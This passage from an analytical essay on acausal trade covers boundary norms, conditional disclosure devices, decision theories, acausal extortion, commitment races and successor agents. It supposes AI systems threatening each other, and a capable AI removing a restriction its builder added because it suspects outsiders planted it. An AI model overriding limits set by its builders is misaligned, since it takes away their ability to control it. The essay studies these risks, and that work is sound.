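The proof is as short for a million members as for two. But line 3 is a claim about every member's code, which nobody has for distant civilisations. The lemma therefore explains how a group could settle on a norm without endless simulation, but not how an outsider could know that the group exists or what its members are like.

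Critch's other reason is that an agent can expect to gain more by producing something the whole population values than by trading with one partner at a time. He expects the most widely accepted norms to concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. He thinks "get my consent before entering my home" is more likely to be widely accepted than "follow this season's fashions", because anyone can notice a boundary, and an agent thinking about one can expect that many others are too. He applies the same norm to civilisations, which should get consent before visiting one another. Critch regards human moral philosophy as a rough attempt at this kind of reasoning.

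One commenter asked why the traders would settle on norms when they could merge their utility functions and maximise the result. Critch answered that merging leaves an agent vulnerable, because somebody has to decide whether to add the utilities or multiply them, and another agent may have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. The agents would need norms about boundaries before they could merge safely.

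Another commenter agreed that reasoning takes less computation than simulation and that it makes sense to think about the whole population, but doubted much of the rest. Nobody knows how to extend the proof method far beyond simple games. Human morality reflects conditions on Earth, while the shared norms may depend on facts we don't know. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, and we might be breaking that norm without realising it. Powerful agents have less to fear from others and so less reason to be considerate. It is also unclear who counts as a member. Humans might not be advanced enough, or might already have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals.

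Critch doesn't think the norms are so compelling that everyone will discover and obey them. Under his approach, a trader doesn't need to know any particular partner, but has to predict what a population will accept after observing only its members on Earth. Norms about consent are a reasonable guess. If they turn out to be wrong, following them will have taken fairly few resources, unlike following a norm that requires a civilisation to devote half its resources to strangers.

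### Revealing motives on conditions

An honest agent may have good reason to hide its code or motives, just as the business partner has good reason to hide a password. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over some territory. The first country offers to split it without knowing whether the second is weak or strong, and the second accepts or fights.

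Suppose, using invented numbers, that the territory in their example is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The second country wins a war 20% of the time if it is weak and 70% if it is strong, so it expects 0.1 from fighting if weak and 0.6 if strong. If the first country thinks both are equally likely, it does best to offer only 0.1. A weak opponent accepts, but a strong one goes to war, which leaves the first country with 0.2 on average and the second with 0.6. If the first country had known that its opponent was strong, it could have kept 0.3 and offered 0.7, which would have been better for both than war.

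The strong country could let inspectors in to see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country won't risk a sneak attack on a guess, but it would attack if it knew where the weak point was. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that examines the other's device, then determines what to reveal and what to do. The strong country's device reveals everything only if the first country's device will accept the 0.3 to 0.7 split and leave the weak point alone. If any player submits a different device, the others keep their secrets from that player and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under punishment, given what it knows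 about itself, including any that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. Players who cannot prove their claims about themselves can reach fewer outcomes, because a deal must also leave nobody with a reason to lie.

These devices recognise only each other, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton relax this by extending the ε-grounded FairBot into a program that discloses and cooperates if the other programs do, whatever their source code. The programs share a random signal, so all their copies stop simulating at the same moment. A cheat can gain when the program cooperates unconditionally, but if ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

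A partner in such a deal needs to know beforehand only the conditions under which an agent will reveal its secrets, not the secrets themselves. But the agent has to prove that the code it displays is the code that runs, and that code may give the secrets away to anyone who reads it. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and private information in separate modules. Or copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that lets out only the agreed terms and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. Devices from different designers may also be incompatible, an objection that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) repeats.

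Conditional disclosure is harder in acausal trade because a distant agent can't admit inspectors or send a copy of itself to a sealed box. A trader that already has the distant agent's full code could run both agents in its own box and act only on the terms they reach. The distant agent would benefit only if the trader really showed this restraint, and would have a reason to help in return only if it could predict that the trader would. Conditional disclosure is therefore much more useful to partners who can meet than to those who can't.

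### Is correlation enough?

Whether one of these partial descriptions is good enough depends on what the trader needs to learn from it. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* mainly argues that people often act on correlation alone. A voter may reason that people who share her views tend to vote or stay at home as she does, so her own vote is evidence that thousands of others will vote too. By the same reasoning, people who favour higher taxes should pay extra voluntarily, but hardly anyone does. According to the post, this is because so few people pay extra that the choice isn't correlated with much.

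Several readers rejected this account. One thought that people vote out of social habit and add the argument afterwards. Another compared regular voters to rocks with "vote" painted on them, but would count even the rocks as coordinating. A third replied that agents coordinate acausally only if an accurate model of what would happen under a different choice has influenced their actions.

Evidential decision theorists can side with the voter. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) explain the theory's intuition that an agent can judge how much an act would bring by considering only the worlds in which it performs the act. If partners nearly always help in the worlds where the agent helps, that is a reason to help, whatever the explanation. Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, instead requires the partner's choice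 to depend on what this particular agent would do.

Suppose a workshop builds a paperclip probe and a staple probe, tosses a coin to set both to "generous" or both to "stingy", and launches them in opposite directions. Without deliberating, the staple probe makes ten paperclips if its setting is generous and one staple if it is stingy. The paperclip probe deliberates, but its setting influences its reasoning, so it acts in line with the setting nine times in ten. It can't inspect its setting.

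If the paperclip probe helps, there is a 90% chance that both settings are generous, so it expects nine paperclips. If it keeps its resources, that chance falls to 10%, and it expects one paperclip from the staple probe and one of its own. An evidential theorist compares nine with two and concludes that the probe should help. A theorist who requires sensitivity concludes that it should keep its resources, because the staple probe's setting would have been the same whatever the paperclip probe decided, and keeping them brings one more paperclip in either case.

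A different staple probe might model the paperclip probe's reasoning, predict its choice correctly 90% of the time and then make the choice it predicted. The expected amounts would again be nine and two, but this time the paperclip probe should help under both theories.

Each standard has its own difficulty. The evidential theorist's advice depends on what the probe knows about itself. If the probe could read its own setting, its choice would tell it nothing more about the staple probe, and the evidential theorist would advise keeping the resources too. Sensitivity depends on what would have happened if the agent's procedure had given a different output. But the output of a fixed program is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what else would be true if 7 + 5 were 13. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay attacking the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, denies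 that such questions have definite answers. The answer seems clear enough when the partner runs a copy of the agent or a good model of it. It is much less clear when the partner merely reasons in a similar way, and a similarity score describes partners of this kind.

A trader that requires sensitivity could not act on a 90% match alone, because both versions of the staple probe match to the same degree. It would also need to know whether the staple probe consults a model of the paperclip probe before it acts. The code that determines this might be a very small part of the staple probe's code, and a trader that knew the answer could do without most of the remaining code.

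## Can the restriction be kept, and does it protect against threats?

Other agents may be able to predict that an agent follows the known-partner restriction and take this into account when deciding how to treat it. These could include agents that might otherwise have helped it and agents that might want to threaten it.

### When refusing strangers makes strangers refuse

Suppose a paperclip agent and a staple agent can't read each other's code, and each chooses a policy of either helping strangers or refusing to deal with them. As in the original trade, each gets 10 if both help and 1 if both refuse. If only one helps, it gets 0 and the other gets 11. The choice of policy is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma.

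Let w be the share of strangers who will choose whatever policy the paperclip agent chooses. The remaining strangers have already chosen. The table shows the agent's expected number of paperclips per stranger.

| Share choosing alike (w) | Agent helps, the rest refuse | Agent refuses, the rest refuse | Agent helps, the rest help | Agent refuses, the rest help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
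| 50% | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

By helping, the agent gains nine paperclips for each stranger who makes the same choice and loses one for each stranger who doesn't. The restriction is therefore self-defeating when w, the share of strangers who make the same choice, is above 10%, whatever the remaining strangers do. With the standard payoffs, the gain and the loss are equal, so w would have to be above 50%.

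A stranger also counts towards w if it can read the paperclip agent's code and helps only when it foresees help in return. The stranger's own version of the restriction would let it trade with the paperclip agent, but it doesn't help because it foresees that the paperclip agent will refuse to help in return.

Strangers who only reason in a similar way are harder to count. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a whole decision procedure, since they may model the problem differently, attend to different evidence about other agents, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. He is discussing how agents bargain, but the same differences would weaken the link between their policies on strangers.

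An agent's knowledge of its own reasons can weaken the link further. Suppose it notices that it is inclined to refuse strangers because it fears extortion. Similar agents probably have the same fear, which is evidence that they will refuse too. The agent already has this evidence before it chooses, so helping strangers despite its fear gives it reason to expect better of the others only if they are likely to overcome their fear in the same way. Philosophers call this reply to evidential reasoning the tickle defence. DiGiovanni uses it to argue that most everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem are not real examples of it.

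Mutual exclusion is therefore a serious drawback among agents that are nearly identical except for their goals, but it matters much less among agents that share only a decision theory.

### Threats from agents one cannot model

A stranger that can model an agent might threaten it instead of helping it. In an acausal threat, the threatener commits to doing something the target dislikes unless the target complies, and expects the target to work this out without any message. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it.

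*Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky on why he doesn't think acausal extortion works. Carrying out a threat uses up resources, so a threatener would prefer to be believed without having to act. The threatener has an incentive to follow through only if the target can tell a real threat from a bluff. To do that, the target needs very strong knowledge of the threatener, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody on Earth has.

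The argument can be put as a calculation. Suppose the threatener gains g if the target complies and loses c if it has to carry out the threat. The target complies with probability r if the threat is real and with probability b if it is a bluff. A real threat is then worth rg − (1 − r)c on average, and a bluff is worth bg. Making the threat real is better only if

(r − b)g > (1 − r)c.

With a gain of 10 and a cost of 2, the threatener can expect the following:

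| Target | Complies with real threats | Complies with bluffs | Value of a real threat | Value of a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can usually tell them apart | 90% | 0% | 8.8 | 0 |
| Cannot tell and often complies | 50% | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| Ignores all threats from strangers | 0% | 0% | −2 | 0 |

If the target can't tell a bluff from a real threat, bluffing is always at least as good for the threatener as making a real threat. Nobody then has a reason to punish the target, but the target still gives things away to bluffers. Ignoring strangers removes their incentive to make either bluffs or real threats.

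The first row is awkward for the known-partner restriction, because the restriction admits exactly the agents whose threats the target has most reason to believe. A target that has read the threatener's code can be sure the threat is real, which gives the threatener a reason to make it real.

Ignorance may also be a temporary defence. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that a person would need to simulate a particular AI in far more detail than a vague idea of one to deal with it acausally. One commenter agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that the argument may not apply to AI systems once they exist.

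### Refusing to give in

An agent that decides case by case gives in whenever complying is less bad than the punishment, so anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten it. Logical decision theorists usually recommend a policy of not giving in. A threatener that foresees refusal expects to lose 2 by making a real threat, so it does better by not making one. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* applies the same rule to acausal and ordinary blackmail, arguing that no rational agent attempts blackmail that doesn't work.

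The policy doesn't require refusing every time. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a rule from Yudkowsky's fiction for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose an even split is fair. If the proposer wants to keep $6, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than $5. If the proposer wants $9, the probability is slightly below 5/9. The proposer can't gain by asking for more than $5, but the other player still accepts most offers that are only slightly unfair.

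A target can treat threats in the same way. Suppose the threatener gains g if the target gives in and loses c if it doesn't. If the target gives in with probability p, the threatener expects pg − (1 − p)c, which is below zero as long as p is less than c/(g + c). If g is 10 and c is 2, the target can give in almost one time in six without making threats profitable. But it can calculate this limit only if it knows g and c. If it knows nothing about them, it should never give in, according to the post.

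The theory behind this policy is unfinished. One commenter asked for a formal version of logical decision theory that yields these results, and another recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their account is wrong. Plenty of people follow a rule of refusing threats without accepting the theory, and a trader could do the same.

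### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats helps only an agent that can recognise them. One commenter on the same post gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would do this for its own benefit even if it had no hope of influencing the owner, so ignoring the warning is a mistake. The commenter's test for a threat is whether carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than never having made it.

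Applying the test requires a baseline, which is what the other agent would have done if it couldn't influence the target. Suppose the staple agent's world contains a thousand paperclips, and the staple agent will spare them if the paperclip agent makes staples. If the staple agent would otherwise have melted them down because it needed the steel, the proposal is an offer, and the paperclip agent may do well to accept. If it has plenty of steel and would melt them only to pressure the paperclip agent, the proposal is a threat. The terms are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the staple agent's motives and circumstances, and a stranger's motives are unknown.

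Even complete source code might not be enough to protect an agent against threats. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down the road, because refusing to give in to a boulder achieves nothing. An agent might therefore try to make itself as unresponsive as a boulder, or send an unresponsive representative. A commenter compares this to customer service staff whose employer gives them no authority to negotiate. The post's defender replies that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders created to make it swerve. To follow this advice, a target needs to know why the other agent is unresponsive. The other agent's code shows how it will behave but may not show who wrote it or why.

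### Commitments that collide

The argument for refusing assumes that threateners adapt to their targets. But a threatener could equally commit to making threats whatever its targets do, and expect them to adapt. Suppose giving in loses the target 10 and the punishment loses it 50. With the threatener's payoff first, the two policies give:

| | Target always refuses | Target gives in |
|---|---|---|
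| **Threatener always threatens** | −2, −50 | 10, −10 |
| **Threatener makes no threats** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the target would refuse and nobody threatens it. In the other, the threatener always threatens and the target gives in. A commenter on the post about giving in to threats points out that each side has the same incentive to ignore the other's policy. Some considerations, such as the chance that targets will support each other, favour the equilibrium without threats, but the commenter thinks others favour the one with threats.

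*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents will bully others when they expect to gain from it and give in to credible threats, so each wants to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels without knowing that the other has done so, they crash.

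Agents that have never been in contact can also get into such a race. Kokotajlo explains that "first" depends on how much an agent has learned or worked out about the other's commitments before making its own, not on clock time. An agent that thinks for longer may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate, so each has a reason to stop thinking and commit early.

Even agents that want only to protect themselves can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what bullying is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have to divide 100 units of energy and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, gives the first 67 and the second 33. If the first agent thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky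 division is fair and the second thinks the Nash division is, they demand 67 and 50 units, or 117 in total. Each regards the other's demand as bullying, so they go to war.

Updateless agents can avoid some of these mistakes. An agent that committed itself before it thought of another fair solution can later do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni grants this, but argues that it doesn't remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demands. If two updateless agents both ignore each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken, and they may have started with different expectations about who will swerve.

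Yudkowsky has suggested a way to reduce the damage from such conflicts. Each side starts from the outcome it thinks fair and lists further outcomes it would accept, each a little worse for both, until the two lists share an outcome. Neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness, and both do better than they would by fighting. DiGiovanni replies that an agent may refuse to take part if it is confident its opponent will back down, because an opponent who no longer fears a fight might demand more.

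An agent that tries to escape the race by not modelling strangers until it has committed itself can't stop them from making commitments of their own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that this strategy makes acausal influence easy to resist. A note added within days withdraws the claim because of a "potentially fatal flaw" and defends only a way to stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster. The known-partner restriction is safer in one respect than a demand made without modelling strangers, because an agent that wants nothing from strangers makes no demand that could conflict with theirs.

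### What the restriction adds to a refusal of threats

Refusing threats and trading only with known partners are separate policies, and an agent could adopt either without the other.

| Proposal | Agent that refuses threats but trades with anyone | Agent that trades only with known partners but has no policy on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Offer from a known agent | Accepts if the terms are good | Accepts if the terms are good |
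| Threat from a known agent | Refuses | May give in |
| Offer from a stranger | Accepts if it recognises the offer | Ignores it |
| Threat from a stranger | Refuses if it recognises the threat | Ignores it |

The restriction adds no protection against threats from known agents, so a restricted trader still needs a policy of refusing them. Against strangers, its main benefit is that the trader doesn't have to work out a baseline or tell a natural boulder from an artificial one. The trader's behavior is also easy to predict, because a threatener only has to establish that it ignores all strangers. An agent that judges each proposal separately may instead tempt strangers to disguise threats as offers. But the restricted trader also gives up every genuine offer from a stranger.

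A trader can avoid some of this loss through ECL, in which it gives weight to the values of distant agents in general and doesn't respond to what any particular stranger has committed to do. A stranger cannot change such a trader's behaviour by threatening it, so fear of threats is a poor reason to give up this kind of cooperation. However, if the terms depend on what each side would do without a deal, as they do under the Nash solution, an agent might get better terms by planning to do harm if there is no deal.

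### How a successor can undo the restriction

A builder that trades only with known partners may still create a successor that trades with anyone. Suppose the builder gives its successor 100 units of resources, and the successor spends 10 of them on the goals of distant agents that the builder could never have modelled. The builder has kept to the restriction, but its resources have still entered the wider trade. It may have known from the successor's code that this would happen, but not who the partners would be or what they would want. Distant agents that can predict this don't need to deal with the builder, because the resources will soon belong to a successor that is willing to trade with them.

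Whether this is bad for the builder depends on why it adopted the restriction. If it did so because it couldn't tell which strangers were good partners, a successor with the same goals benefits the builder by getting 15 units' worth of help in return for 10. But if the builder wanted protection from threats, it has handed its resources to an agent that may understand threateners well enough to make their threats worth carrying out.

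Other kinds of known partners can also pass the benefits of a trade on to third parties. If the staple agent also trades with a thumbtack agent, the staples it gets from the paperclip agent may let it spend more of its own steel on thumbtacks.

The builder could write the restriction into the successor's code. If the rule allowed trade only with agents whose code and motives the successor knows, it would admit more partners as the successor got better at modelling them. Limiting trade to agents the builder knew would keep the rule narrow, but the Löbian obstacle makes it hard to guarantee that the successor and everything it builds will follow it. Some people have proposed agents that are indifferent to acausal deals or never think about distant agents, but *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI would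 remove such a block, suspecting that hostile outsiders had put it there.

### Leaving the trade to the successor

If the successor is likely to trade with strangers anyway, the builder might deliberately let it decide whom to trade with. For now, the builder would deal only with the successor and promise nothing to anyone else. This makes sense only if the successor shares the builder's goals or the builder can rely on it for some other reason, which, as Soares argues, is hard to verify.

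The main benefit is that the successor may be able to model far more partners. Because of Armstrong's double decrease, if each side raised the probability it gives to its partner's existence from a quarter to three quarters, the gain would be nine times as large. Waiting would then be worthwhile even if most possible trades were lost in the meantime.

Waiting also reduces the risk of a foolish commitment. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself. He also tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately couldn't make the threat credible. Christiano similarly argues that an AI that does what people want would let them take more time before doing anything irreversible, which is a reason to prefer it to an unaligned AI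 that would probably be a good successor.

An agent that waits may find that others have already made their demands. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can either pass, which makes the pot grow, or take the larger share and end the game. Their combined payoff is highest if both keep passing, but each wants to take the larger share just before the other does. How much a late successor loses depends on how it responds to early demands. If others can predict that it will reliably refuse demands made to exploit its lateness, they have little reason to hurry.

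Some bargains can be lost even if nobody else acts, because an agent learns something that removes its reason to agree. One example is an agreement between two distant agents that whichever turns out to be rich will help the other. Suppose two civilisations with different goals know that one of them will have 100 units of resources and the other none, with equal chances. Each values the resources spent on its goals at the square root of their amount. Without a deal, each has an even chance of getting 10 or nothing, for an average of 5. If they agree beforehand that the rich one will spend half its resources on the other's goals, each is certain to get about 7.1. Once they know which is rich, keeping the agreement only lowers the rich one's result from 10 to 7.1. A builder that leaves the bargain to its successor may therefore lose it, since the successor may already know that it is rich.

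This problem came up in the comments on Christiano's 2018 post about handing control to a simulated civilisation. A commenter thought that leaving some questions in moral philosophy until after people had learned to build safe AI would lose a lot of value. Christiano asked whether this meant making moral trades now, from behind a veil of ignorance, before the parties know their positions. He agreed that waiting would lose some value but doubted it would lose much. He felt strongly that people should make the trades they would have made behind the veil, and saw no need for them to actually be behind it. He expected most people, though not everyone, to agree, and thought acausal trade could restore most of the gains.

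Christiano also considered how much a person should spend on himself instead of on impartial goals, another question one might want to settle early. He divided his own resources about equally and guessed that spending everything on himself would make his life only 10–20% better, so getting the division somewhat wrong would make little difference to him. He also doubted that people could make such trades early in history, because the parts of them that care about their own short-term welfare don't act on abstract reasoning.

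Christiano's answer on the veil of ignorance is convincing only if the builder makes its successor updateless, because a successor that followed causal or ordinary evidential decision theory and knew it was rich would keep everything. The successor's partner also has to be able to predict whether the successor is updateless. Christiano guesses that most people share his intuition, but even if they do, that would be weak evidence about agents that are nothing like people.

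An updateless successor also needs to know how early to imagine making its choice. If it imagines choosing just before it learned that it was rich, it honours the bargain between the two civilisations. If it imagines choosing before it knew what its goals would be, it might also have to honour the pre-existence deals that Armstrong left out of his model. Christiano mentioned this question in the same discussion and left it open.
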